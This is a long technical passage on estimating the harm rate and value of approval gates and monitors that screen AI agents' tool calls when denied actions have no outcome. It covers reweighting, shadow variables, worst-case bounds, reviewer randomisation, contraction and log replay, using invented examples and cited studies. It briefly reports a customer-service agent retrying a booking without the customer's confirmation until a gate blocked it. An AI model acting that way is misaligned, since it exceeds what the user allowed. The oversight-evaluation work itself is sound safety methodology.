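Poor evaluation can also lead a developer to pick the wrong model. In their 2019 study, Kozodoi and colleagues ranked versions of one model by their AUC on accepted loans and by their AUC on a representative sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so choosing by performance on accepted loans was hardly better than choosing at random. But the versions differed only in their settings, and some may have been nearly equally good.

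### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is a feature that predicts the outcome but is unrelated to approval among requests with the same outcome and the same other features. If the log contains one, the analyst can estimate q even though reviewers used hidden information.

Suppose that a security scanner ran silently on all 1,500 type B requests, and reviewers never saw its warnings:

| Scanner | Requests | Approved and harmless | Approved and harmful |
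|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 572 | 288 | 24 |
| No warning | 928 | 576 | 12 |

Reviewers approved 55% of the requests with a warning and 63% of the others. Since they couldn't see the warnings, the likely explanation is that more of the requests with warnings were dangerous and the reviewers noticed the danger in some other way. The size of the difference shows how good they were at it. Let each approved harmless action stand for u requests and each approved harmful one for v. Both groups must add up to their known totals:

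288u + 24v = 572

576u + 12v = 928

The solution is v = 6 and u ≈ 1.49. The 36 approved harmful actions therefore stand for 216 requests, which is the true number, and the harm rate is 14.4%.

This works only if the scanner predicts harm well. If its warnings were unrelated to harm, the two equations would give the same information and have no unique solution. Even with a useful scanner, the estimate is sensitive to chance. If four of the 24 harmful actions with a warning had been in the other group, with the number of approvals in each group unchanged, the estimated harm rate would be 19.9%.

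Warnings can be an invalid shadow variable even when they are hidden from reviewers. Suppose the scanner detects missing backups, while the reviewers know about customer demonstrations. Then harmful requests without a warning are mostly harmful because of a demonstration, and reviewers will deny a larger share of them than of harmful requests with a warning. The warning is therefore related to approval among equally harmful requests, and the equations give the wrong answer.

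An analyst can pick a useless shadow variable, as happened with the German bank's records. In a 2013 study, Bücker and coauthors chose the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address, because it was the feature least related to acceptance. Bücker later reproduced the study's results and found that this feature hardly predicted default. Its test statistic was 0.33, and Bücker used 10 as the minimum for a useful predictor. The published estimate implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for good borrowers than for bad ones with the same recorded features. In the reanalysis, the data were compatible with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000 times, and Bücker doesn't guarantee that even this range has the usual 95% coverage.

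None of the other 12 features on the scorecard would have worked either. Only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, but it also strongly influenced acceptance. Bücker found no usable feature among six in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014, although that result is less reliable because LendingClub records accepted and rejected applications differently.

### Why a good selector leaves no shadow variable

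Bücker proves that this was not due to chance. The proof assumes that a lender's scorecard predicts default as well as its type of formula can from the recorded features. It also assumes that a safer score always means a better chance of acceptance, and that anything else affecting acceptance is unrelated to the features and to repayment. The proof then considers any one feature, such as time in the current job, with the others held fixed.

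No recorded feature can both help predict default and have no influence on the decision, so none can be a useful shadow variable. If the score changes with time in the job, for example, so does the chance of acceptance, which means the feature influenced the decision. If the score doesn't change, the scorecard makes its best prediction without the feature, so the feature adds nothing to the prediction of default, at least in any form the scorecard could use.

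The proof allows some exceptions. A scorecard that only adds up points can't use a feature that is risky at both extremes and safe in the middle, so that pattern could still be a shadow variable. Exceptions may also arise if the lender tried to predict a different outcome from the analyst's or built its scorecard from a different group of people. But a feature that the scorecard merely underused doesn't work as a shadow variable. In Bücker's simulations, such features still influenced acceptance almost as much as they predicted the outcome.

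Human reviewers fit the proof's assumptions less well. They get tired and overlook things, they deny actions for reasons other than harm, and the log may contain facts that weren't on their screens. An approval log is therefore more likely than a bank's records to contain a shadow variable. But good reviewers will have used any obvious sign of danger they could see, and their denied requests differ more from the approved ones than other reviewers' do. The proof applies most closely to logs in which an automatic gate made the decisions by predicting harm from the recorded features.

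Even a valid shadow variable will usually predict approval, because dangerous requests are more likely both to have warnings and to be denied. Checking whether a candidate feature predicts approval therefore won't show whether it is valid. The analyst has to know how reviewers made their decisions and what they could see.

### Treating unanimous denials as harmful

Type C has no approvals to reweight or extrapolate from. For cases like this, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using the reviewers' judgement as the outcome. The analyst first estimates the probability of approval from the features, then uses the reviewers' judgement where that probability is very low (below 5% in the paper's tests). The model trains on these labels and the approved requests, which the analyst can also reweight.

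The researchers tested this on calls to a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 47,305 children, and the outcome was whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, the added labels made no overall difference, because staff were rarely near-unanimous in deciding against an investigation. The method helped a great deal on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed those outcomes so that the staff's confident decisions were correct. The test therefore shows that a model can learn what experts know, but it doesn't establish that experts are right when they agree.

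For type C, this has the same effect as counting every denial as harm. The gate blocks these requests, and would block them even if their true harm rate were 1%. Reviewers may also be unanimous because company policy forbids sending data outside, in which case their denials are not judgements about harm.

Agreement is harder to measure when only one person reviews each request. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) train a model of the experts' decisions and estimate how much each expert's past decisions affect a given prediction. If the model is confident and its confidence doesn't depend on a small group of experts, they infer that the experts agree. They warn that experts can also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out.

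### Asking experts what would have happened

Experts can also look at individual denied requests and estimate what each would have done. This adds new evidence, because an expert may know things the log leaves out.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used such estimates for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Of 2,497 patients, 1,429 had died after doctors withdrew life support, or had suffered organ failure or another arrest, so nobody could observe whether their brains would have recovered. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and chose one of seven ranges for the chance of recovery with continued treatment. The researchers then trained models with different amounts of weight on these guesses:

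| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from experts' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on guesses | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on guesses | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The model trained only on known outcomes predicted far better chances for patients whose outcomes were unknown than the experts did. This difference did not show in its AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions. The closer the models' predictions came to the experts' estimates, the less accurate their predicted probabilities were for patients with known outcomes. Some of that loss came from the extra weight that the second and third models gave to known bad outcomes. In another type of model without the extra weight, adding the guessed outcomes raised the squared error from 0.120 to 0.173.

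If hidden information matters, some loss of accuracy on known cases should be expected. A gate that correctly predicts 14.4% for type B will score worse on the approved requests, where the rate was 4%, than a gate that predicts 4%. The loss is therefore not evidence for or against the guesses, which Shen and colleagues are careful not to treat as true outcomes.

For an approval log, rough guesses may be good enough, because the company only needs to know whether q for type B is above or below 5.9%. If engineers review a random sample of the denied requests and put the average at 30%, they could be overestimating by a factor of five and the decision would still be to block. The reviewers would ideally be people who didn't make the original denials, and they would have the information the log lacks, such as the schedule of demonstrations. The company can also mix in approved requests whose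 outcomes it knows but the engineers don't, to check whether the engineers tend to exaggerate danger.

### Choosing a method or reporting a range

The first step is to bound the harm rate without assumptions, by calculating it once as if none of the denied actions would have done harm and once as if all of them would have. For type A, the range is 0.5% to 3.0%. This is entirely below 4.8%, so the gate can approve installs without any estimate of the denied actions' outcomes. The range is 2.4% to 42.4% for type B and 0% to 100% for type C.

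Where the range includes the break-even rate, the best method depends on how the decisions came about:

- If an automatic rule made them from features in the log, selection is ignorable. A model trained on the approved requests is a reasonable start, with reweighting if the company needs an overall harm rate and the weights are moderate. Self-training is worth trying when there are many features and some representative outcomes to test it on.
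- If people made them using hidden information, a selection model is worth trying only when something like random assignment to reviewers changed the chance of approval. A shadow variable needs a strong predictor of harm and a good reason to think it was unrelated to the reviewers' own information.
- If reviewers never approved a type of request, the options are expert guesses or approving a few requests on purpose. Unanimity can justify continuing to block the requests, but not a claim about how harmful they are.

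For human decisions without a good source of outside evidence, the company should report a range. It can narrow the range by limiting how well reviewers could have told harmful requests from harmless ones. Let k be the number of times more likely they were to approve a harmless request than a harmful one with the same features. Each approved harmful action then stands for k times as many requests as each approved harmless one, so the harm rate for type B is

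36 / (36 + 864 / k)

| k | Harm rate, all type B requests | Value of approving all 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 240 |
| 1.2 | 4.8% | 0 |
| 1.65 | 6.4% | −526 |
| 2 | 7.7% | −923 |
| 4 | 14.3% | −3,000 |
| No limit | 42.4% | −11,856 |

Bücker applied the same kind of limit to the German scorecard. When k could be as high as 1.65, only one of the nine coefficients, the one for the worst class of credit bureau score, still had a clear sign after accounting for sampling error.

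For type B, the decision changes at k = 1.2. In the invented example, k is about 4 because reviewers approved 67% of the harmless requests and 17% of the harmful ones. Real reviewers may be much less discerning. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands, so k would have been only 1.16 even if they had approved every harmless one. With reviewers like that, the type B harm rate would be at most 4.6%, and approving everything would be slightly profitable. The company can estimate its own k by showing reviewers realistic dangerous requests that can't run.

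## Estimating how a new approval rule would perform

Before replacing the reviewers with a gate, the company needs to know how much the gate would earn. Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. The calculations below score each request separately and leave out whatever an agent does after a denial.

### Stricter rules are easier to score than looser ones

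As with loans, the log is enough to score any rule that only adds denials, without any assumption about the missing outcomes. If the company kept the reviewers' approvals of type A and denied everything else, it would approve 7,800 actions with 39 harms, worth 7,800 − 21 × 39 = 6,981 units. The reviewers' decisions are worth 8,700 − 21 × 75 = 7,125 units, so the stricter rule would be worth 144 units less.

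Looser rules approve some requests that reviewers denied, so their scores do depend on such assumptions:

| Rule | Estimate from the log | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' decisions | 7,125 | 7,125 |
| Reviewers' type A approvals only | 6,981 | 6,981 |
| Approve all of A, deny B and C | 7,160 | 7,097 |
| Approve all of A and B, deny C | 7,400 | 4,061 |

The last two estimates come from reweighting. The estimate for type A is nearly right and the one that adds type B is badly wrong, but there is no way to tell this from the log.

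The third rule approves 700 fewer requests than the reviewers did, but it also approves the 200 installs that they denied. Each of those installs could earn 1 unit or lose 20, so without further assumptions the rule could be worth anything from 2,981 to 7,181 units. To get an exact score, a company has to keep the reviewers and use the gate only to block requests they approve.

### Inverse-probability and doubly robust estimates

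Write π(x) for the chance that the new rule approves a request with features x, and p(x) for the approval probability under the reviewers. The inverse-probability estimate of the rule's total value is the sum, over all requests, of

π(x) × (D / p(x)) × (1 − 21Y)

Denied requests have D = 0 and add nothing to the estimate, so their missing outcomes don't affect it. Each approved request gets the weight 1/p(x), as before. If the new rule approves all of A and B, the type A approvals contribute 6,981 × 8,000/7,800 = 7,160 units and the type B approvals contribute 144 × 1,500/900 = 240, which gives the total of 7,400 in the table.

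The estimate is right on average if p(x) is correct, selection is ignorable, and p(x) is above zero wherever the new rule might approve. A rule that also approves type C breaks the last condition. The formula still returns 7,400 for that rule, because type C has no approved rows to add to the sum. Software that doesn't check overlap therefore counts 500 approvals as worth zero without warning.

Off-policy methods usually assume that the log has a result for each action the old rule chose. Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback* that conventional methods don't directly apply when rejected cases, such as loan applications, have no outcome. The invented company avoids this problem by giving every denial a value of 0. If the harm from a denial depends on the request, the company has to estimate that harm too.

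A doubly robust estimate adds a harm model m(x), trained on the approved requests. It replaces Y with the model's prediction, then uses the approved requests to correct the prediction. The total is the sum of

π(x) × [1 − 21 × (m(x) + (D / p(x)) × (Y − m(x)))]

Suppose the harm model wrongly predicts a 2% harm rate for type B, or 30 harms in 1,500 requests. For the 900 approved requests it predicts 18 harms, but 36 occurred. Multiplying the shortfall of 18 by 1,500/900 gives a correction of 30, which raises the estimate to 60 harms, or 4%, the same as from reweighting. If instead the harm model is right about the approved requests and p(x) is wrong, the correction averages zero and the estimate is again 4%. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right.

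But 4% is still wrong for type B. The correction compares the harm model's predictions with the outcomes of approved requests, so double robustness protects against a poor model of the recorded features but not against reviewers' use of information that the log doesn't record. Liu and colleagues use a method of this kind to score rules for fairness as well as accuracy, and they also have to assume ignorable selection and overlap to get a single answer.

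Whichever formula the company uses, it should fit p(x) and m(x) on one part of the log and calculate the score on another, then swap the parts and average the scores. Otherwise, the models will have fit chance patterns in the same rows used to calculate the score.

### Worst-case bounds on a rule's value

Statisticians call the assumption-free ranges from the previous section worst-case bounds. The idea goes back to the econometrician Charles Manski. For the whole log, the harm rate is between 0.75% (75 in 10,000) and 13.75% (1,375 in 10,000).

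The gap between the upper and lower bounds on a rule's value depends only on the denied requests that the rule would approve. The rule that approves all of A and B would approve 800 of them. Its value is 7,925 units if none of those actions would have done harm and −8,875 if all of them would have. The reviewers' value of 7,125 lies between these bounds, so the log alone isn't enough to tell whether the new rule would be an improvement.

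To choose between two rules, the company should bound the difference between them, because unknowns that affect both rules cancel. Approving all of A and B yields between −8,875 and 7,925 units, while approving all of A only yields between 2,981 and 7,181. Adding type B can gain at most 744 units and could lose 11,856. Subtracting the low end of the second range from the high end of the first gives a possible gain of 4,944 units, which is too high because it assumes that the 200 doubtful installs approved by both rules turn out well under one rule and badly under the other.

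Liu and colleagues study a harder version of this problem. They ask whether an existing rule is on the frontier, meaning that no alternative would be at least as accurate for each of two groups of people and at least as fair, and better on one of the three. Missing outcomes affect the measured accuracy of every rule, so they have to compare all the rules under the same possible set of missing outcomes. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' approval rates are, which lets them check whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the existing rule on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

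This result is useful to a company with a wide range, because the company can sometimes prove that one rule is worse than another without knowing how well either performs. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026, and the software and real applications are still under development.

### Narrowing the bounds by limiting hidden information

Worst-case bounds allow for the possibility that every denied install would have been harmful, which is implausible. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) lets the analyst rule out such extremes. One of its assumptions is that the harm rate among denied requests is at most Γ times the rate among approved requests with the same features, where Γ is the highest ratio the analyst considers possible. Setting Γ = 1 assumes that denied requests are no more harmful than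 comparable approved ones, and a large enough Γ gives the worst-case bounds again.

The previous section instead limited k, which describes how well reviewers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Rambachan and colleagues argue that it can be hard to reason about how hidden information affected other people's past decisions, so they put the limit on the outcomes. Each limit can be converted into the other. For type B, k = 2 corresponds to a ratio of 3.3.

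At a given Γ, denied installs would have done up to 200 × 0.5% × Γ = Γ harms and denied type B actions up to 600 × 4% × Γ = 24Γ. The rule that approves all of A and B is therefore worth at least 7,925 − 525Γ:

| Γ | Lowest value of approving all of A and B | Compared with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,400 | +275 |
| 1.5 | 7,138 | +13 |
| 2 | 6,875 | −250 |
| 4 | 5,825 | −1,300 |
| 7.5 | 3,988 | −3,137 |

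The rule might do worse than the reviewers once Γ passes about 1.52. Rambachan and colleagues call such a turning point a breakdown level. They used one with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. A credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes if the analyst ignored hidden information. They reported how much hidden information it would take for that difference to vanish, instead of defending one value of Γ, so that readers can judge whether that much is plausible.

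Parts of the same rule can have very different breakdown levels. The 200 extra installs are worth at least 200 − 21Γ units, so they stay profitable until denied installs are 9.5 times as harmful as approved ones. The 600 extra type B approvals are worth at least 600 − 504Γ units and may start losing money at a ratio of only 1.19. The company would do better to approve all installs and leave type B to the reviewers. In the invented example, this gains 116 units.

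Rambachan and colleagues also narrow the range with a proxy, a second outcome that is known even for denied cases. For example, a bank that denied someone a mortgage may still see whether they default on a credit card. They assume that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often among denied and approved cases.

The silent security scanner from the previous section can serve as a proxy. Among approved type B requests, its warnings matched the outcome in 600 of 900 cases, so it was wrong a third of the time. It gave a warning for 260 of the 600 denied type B requests, or 43.3%. If it was wrong for a third of those too, their true harm rate is within 33.3 percentage points of 43.3%, or between 10% and 76.7%. Even the lower limit is above the break-even rate of 4.8%, so approving the denied type B requests would lose money.

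This argument fails if the scanner's accuracy differs between harmful and harmless requests. A scanner that rarely flags harmless requests but misses most harmful ones would be right less often among denied requests, because a larger share of them are harmful. In the example, the scanner is right two-thirds of the time for both kinds, so this problem doesn't arise.

### Comparing randomly assigned reviewers

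The strongest evidence in an ordinary log often comes from disagreement between reviewers. If requests are assigned to reviewers at random, and one reviewer approves requests that another would have denied, the results of those approvals show what some of the other reviewer's denied actions would have done.

Suppose the company sends half of its 1,500 type B requests at random to strict reviewers and half to lenient ones, with these results:

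| Reviewers | Requests | Approved | Harmful | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 750 | 300 | 3 | 237 |
| Lenient | 750 | 600 | 33 | −93 |

Since the two groups received similar requests, their values are comparable. If strict reviewers handled all 1,500 requests, the company could expect about 474 units instead of the 144 it earns now. This estimate depends on random assignment but requires no assumptions about how the reviewers think.

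Suppose also that lenient reviewers would approve every request that strict ones would. The lenient group's 300 extra approvals are then requests that the strict group would have denied. They led to 30 extra harms, so such requests are harmful 10% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 14%, which is entirely above the break-even rate.

Economists call the reviewer assignment an instrumental variable, or instrument: something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. In an approval log, the 10% estimate depends on these conditions:

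- The groups must differ in how often they approve. The log can confirm this.
- Assignment must be random, at least among requests with the same recorded features. If the most experienced reviewers get the hardest requests, the comparison fails.
- The reviewer must affect the outcome only through the decision. A lenient reviewer who watches each command run and stops it when something looks wrong would violate this.
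- Lenient reviewers must approve everything that strict ones would. The usual name is monotonicity.

Monotonicity is the hardest assumption to believe. Rambachan and colleagues consider it particularly unlikely to hold when the instrument is the random assignment of decision-makers, because people differ in what they notice as well as in how strict they are. For example, one reviewer may know the databases well, while another knows the company's network.

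A weaker condition, average monotonicity, requires only that each request's chance of approval tends to rise with the reviewer's overall approval rate. Even this can fail. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists who more often diagnosed pneumonia from the X-rays of healthy patients also more often missed it in sick ones, so they differed in skill or effort, not just in how readily they made the diagnosis. The paper suggests that violations may matter less in criminal courts, where judges probably share a presumption of innocence, and recommends surveys or experiments to learn what decision-makers presume in other settings.

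In the invented example, the decision survives even if monotonicity fails. The lenient group approved 600 of 750 requests and the strict group would have approved 300 of the same 750, so at least 150 requests are acceptable to both. At most 450 are acceptable only to the lenient group. These must include at least 30 of the 33 harms, since the strict group's approvals would have included only three. Their harm rate is therefore at least 30/450, or 6.7%, which is still above break-even. (This treats the two groups' requests as identical and ignores chance differences.)

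The company can also check monotonicity directly by showing strict reviewers a sample of requests that went to lenient reviewers, and vice versa, and asking what they would have decided. These second opinions don't affect the agent and take only the reviewers' time.

### Requests that every reviewer denies

The lenient group still denied 150 of its 750 requests. If strict reviewers would have denied those too, comparing the groups can't show what the actions would have done, because neither group would have approved them. The same applies to all 500 type C requests.

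The lenient group's results give tighter bounds for type B. At least 33 of its 750 requests were harmful, and at most 33 + 150 = 183 were. Because requests were assigned at random, the harm rate for all type B requests is also between 4.4% and 24.4%. Without the reviewers' identities, the range was 2.4% to 42.4%. Chen and colleagues prove a general version, which calculates a range for each reviewer and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The result is the narrowest possible range if we assume only that the instrument is valid.

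At 4.4%, the best possible case, approving all 1,500 type B requests would earn 114 units. This is less than the reviewers' 144, so the company can reject the idea without assuming monotonicity. But with only two fewer harms in the lenient group, 31 instead of 33, the best case would have exceeded the reviewers' total.

The case is much stronger with the modest extra assumption, which is probably true, that the requests both groups deny are at least as dangerous as those on which they disagree. If at least 10% of the 150 requests that the lenient group denied are harmful, the harm rate for type B is at least 4.4% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.4%, and approving everything would lose at least 516 units. Some researchers go further and extend the trend across reviewers to an imaginary one who approves everything. With two groups and a straight line, that also gives 6.4%. The true rate is 14.4%, because half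 of the requests that everyone denied were harmful, while the straight line implies only 10%.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which one ratio gives the exact harm rate for all requests. For two groups, the ratio is

(difference in harms per request) / (difference in approvals per request)

which is 0.04/0.4, or 10%, the same number as before. But here it claims to be the harm rate for all of type B, when the true rate is 14.4%. The condition is that hidden features which make a request more dangerous must not change how much the reviewer assignment affects its approval. In the example they do. The most dangerous requests get denied by everyone, so it makes no difference who reviews them. Chen and colleagues say that this condition may often be implausible, and anyone who reports the ratio should say which group of requests it describes.

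### Contraction

The reviewer comparison evaluates approval decisions that people made. To evaluate a gate, *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction, which starts from the lenient reviewers' approvals and lets the gate remove some of them. Suppose the log has enough detail for a model to rank type B requests by risk. The steps are:

1. Take the 600 requests that the lenient group approved. Their outcomes are known.
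2. Rank them by the gate's predicted risk.
3. Deny the riskiest until the approval rate matches the one for comparison. The strict and lenient groups together approved 60%, so the gate must approve 450 of the lenient group's 750 requests. It denies the riskiest 150 of the 600.
4. Count the harms that remain. If the 150 denied requests include 22 of the 33 harms, 11 remain.
5. Divide by all 750 requests. The failure rate is 11/750, or 1.5%, against 36/1,500, or 2.4%, for the reviewers.

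At the same approval rate, the gate lets through about 39% fewer harms. The method works without the outcomes of denied actions, but it can't evaluate an approval rate above the lenient group's 80%. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on a small number of harms. The 95% confidence interval for the gate's harm rate runs from about 0.7% to 2.6%, which includes the reviewers' 2.4%.

The gate scores higher at the average approval rate, but strict reviewers alone would do better. Scaled to 1,500 requests, they would earn 474 units, compared with 438 for lenient reviewers with the gate.

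The more serious limitation is that contraction evaluates the gate together with the lenient reviewers. They had already removed 150 requests, half of them harmful, using information that the gate may not have. A gate working alone would have to find those requests itself. At the reviewers' rate, 750 requests would lead to 18 harms, seven more than with the gate. Approving just 14 of the requests that the lenient reviewers had denied would probably eliminate that advantage. Rambachan and colleagues point out that, more generally, contraction reports one value from the range that the data allow. Contraction is a fair test of a gate that vetoes lenient reviewers' approvals, but it overstates how well a gate would perform if it replaced those reviewers.

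### Evidence from bail decisions

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known use of these ideas in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases to predict which defendants would get into trouble if released, chiefly by missing a court date. In one simulation, using the algorithm could cut such trouble by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more trouble.

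The algorithm would release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the simulation needed outcomes that nobody had observed. The researchers estimated these from the outcomes of released defendants and varied how much riskier the jailed ones might be. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, they could also apply the algorithm to the defendants whom lenient judges released, as in contraction, and compare the results with those of stricter judges. These checks make it much harder to attribute the whole gain to hidden information, but the headline figures come from simulations, and no court tried the algorithm.

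Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When overruling it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have. Any extra information these judges had didn't make up for their mistakes.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that found the opposite for a simpler algorithm. The experiment randomised whether judges saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula with nine inputs about age and criminal history. A judge could require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but their decisions were no more accurate. The formula alone would have made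 significantly more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judges with a large language model also lowered accuracy.

These results can all be right, because the studies used different algorithms, courts and measures of performance. A company can't infer from any of them whether its own gate would beat its own reviewers, but it can copy the Wisconsin design.

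### Randomising who sees the gate's advice

In that design, the gate makes a recommendation for every request, but the reviewer sees it only for a randomly chosen subset. The reviewer still makes every decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the difference in error rates between reviewers with and without the recommendation can be calculated exactly, even though neither error rate can.

A reviewer can make two kinds of error, approving harmful actions and denying harmless ones. The log shows how many harmful actions were approved. The number of harmless actions denied equals the total number of harmless requests minus the number of those approved, and only the total is unknown. Because the two groups were formed at random, that total is the same in both on average, so it cancels when one group's error count is subtracted from the other's.

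For type B, the lenient reviewers approved 30 more harmful actions and 270 more harmless ones than the strict reviewers, so they made 240 fewer errors. But approving a harmful action costs the company 20 units and denying a harmless one forgoes 1, so the lenient reviewers' decisions left it 30 × 20 − 270 × 1 = 330 units worse off. Counting all errors equally would have led the company to choose the wrong reviewers, so it should set its costs before comparing error rates. The cancellation also works when the costs are unequal.

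The same experiment can put bounds on how a gate would perform if it decided alone, although nobody has let it do so. The width of the bounds depends on how the gate disagrees with the reviewers. In Wisconsin, among 943 cases decided without the recommendation, the formula would have required bail in 195 where the judge required none, and the results of those releases are known. It would have recommended release in only 89 where the judge required bail, and the results of release are missing for those. Because the formula was harsher than the judges, most of the disagreements could be checked. If a gate is looser than the reviewers, most of its disagreements can't be checked, so its bounds would be much wider.

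Advice must also affect the outcome only through the reviewer's decision. In Wisconsin, this assumption would fail if a judge told defendants about the recommendation and that changed their behavior. With software agents, the company should keep the gate's recommendation out of the agent's conversation until the action has run.

### Choosing a rule when only a range is known

Chen and colleagues train a model directly on ranges like the 4.4% to 24.4% for type B, and it picks the answer whose worst possible error is smallest. They count all errors equally, but the same method works with the company's costs. If the true harm rate is 24.4%, approving a type B request is worse than denying it by 21 × 0.244 − 1 = 4.1 units. If the true rate is 4.4%, denying it is worse than approving it by 1 − 21 × 0.044 = 0.08 units. The method therefore clearly favors denying type B requests, even though the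 range includes the break-even rate.

A test of the method used 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment outcomes. Ten simulated loan officers with different habits were randomly assigned applications, and the outcomes of the loans they refused were hidden. The officers also used information that the models couldn't see. The more this information influenced the decisions, the more the new method improved on a model trained only on the loans that the simulated officers approved, whereas reweighting those loans hardly helped.

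The method that used ranges also did better than the one that used the exact ratio, even in simulations where the condition for the ratio held. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the ratio is hard to estimate. When reviewers barely differ, its denominator is close to zero, so small estimation errors produce large errors in the ratio. A company with only a few reviewers per type of request should probably prefer the range for the same reason.

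### Whether reviewer fatigue could replace random assignment

Many companies have only one reviewer for each agent, often the developer who started it, so there is no second reviewer to compare them with. But the same reviewer can become more lenient during the day. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Rambachan and colleagues mention studies that use similar variation, with the shift or day of the week when a patient arrives at a hospital as an instrument for whether a doctor orders a test.

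Position in a session is a poor instrument in an ordinary log, mainly because agents do different things early and late. A coding agent may start by reading files and finish by changing a shared database or deploying the result. Late approvals may then cause more harm because the requests are more dangerous, regardless of who reviews them. People who reach their fiftieth prompt may also be hastier than those who stop at ten. In addition, a tired reviewer may be slower to notice and stop an action that is going wrong.

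Monotonicity is doubtful too, because tired people may approve more overall, but some will deny a complicated request to avoid reading it. Like the radiologists, they become less accurate as well as more lenient.

Even without these problems, the effect may be too small to use. Suppose reviewers approve 58% of 750 early type B requests and 62% of 750 late ones. The late group has only 30 extra approvals, so the estimated harm rate among them would have a margin of error of about 40 percentage points. The comparison between strict and lenient reviewers had 300 extra approvals and a margin of about four points.

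Reviewer fatigue can serve as an instrument if requests reach each reviewer in random order. A company could put requests from many agents into one queue and shuffle those that can wait a few minutes, so that the same kind of request is equally likely to be a reviewer's fifth or fiftieth. It would also need someone other than the reviewer to watch for harm. But a company that can shuffle a shared queue can usually assign requests to reviewers at random, which produces larger differences in approval rates and doesn't rely on fatigue.

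## Replaying agent logs and rerunning blocked actions

The estimates so far treat each request separately, but an agent's next request depends on whether its last one was approved. If an action ran, the log can't show whether the agent would have retried, taken another route or given up if it had been denied. To predict how a new gate would perform, a company has to know how the rest of the run would go under that gate.

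### How a denial changes the run

The message that comes with a denial affects what the agent does next. In the simulated customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, one small model made about 1.9 attempts per denied action after a bare denial and about 1.4 when the denial included an explanation. A company that rewords its denials may therefore get different behaviour from the same agent under the same rule.

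*NOMOS* (2026) describes a run in which a gate changed the outcome. A customer confirmed a flight booking, the first attempt failed on a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking the customer. The gate blocked the second attempt because each confirmation covered only one attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. Without the gate, the second attempt would have run, and the log would not show how the agent responds to a block.

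### Replaying a run to the first difference

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much we can learn about a new gate from a log before switching it on. A second model, the monitor, gives each proposed tool call a risk score. The logged gate let every call run. The new gate will block any call that scores above 0.94.

Their example is an invented run of four steps:

| Step | Risk score | Logged gate | New gate |
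|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | runs | runs |
| 2 | 0.20 | runs | runs |
| 3 | 0.97 | runs | blocks |
| 4 | 0.30 | runs | depends on what follows the block |

To replay the run, we apply the new gate's rule to the recorded scores without running anything. The two gates agree on the first two steps, so the log shows exactly what would have happened up to then. They first differ at step 3, where the new gate would have blocked the call. The logged step 4 is no longer relevant, because the agent chose it after seeing that call's result.

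Each logged run then belongs to one of three groups:

- Agreeing: the new gate would have made the same decision at every step, so the logged outcome stands.
- Stopped: the new gate would have blocked a call and ended the run. Harm before the block still counts, and harm after it doesn't.
- Continuing: the new gate would have blocked a call and let the agent carry on. The log has no outcome for what the agent would have done next.

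The harm rate under the new gate is the number of harmful runs in all three groups divided by the total number of runs. If the gate ends the run when it blocks an action, the third group is empty and the log is enough to calculate this rate. In one test, replaying 1,000 logged runs gave a predicted harm rate of 3.9%, and 1,000 live runs with the gate on gave 3.0%. The difference of 0.9 percentage points was within the 3-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

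A gate that lets the agent retry is harder to assess, especially in long runs. When Zhao and colleagues replayed such a gate on a log of runs with up to 40 steps, it matched the log at the first step in 77% of runs, but at every step in only 57%. From the log, they could only narrow the harm rate to between 4.3% and 47.3%.

### Three assumptions behind a replay

The first assumption is that the model, the tools, the users and the software that serves the model all stay as they were when the company collected the log. A model upgrade breaks this assumption. When Zhao and colleagues gave a newer model the inputs from 99 logged runs, it reproduced none of them in full, while the original model reproduced all 99. A company that changes its model and its gate together can't learn much about the combination from the old log.

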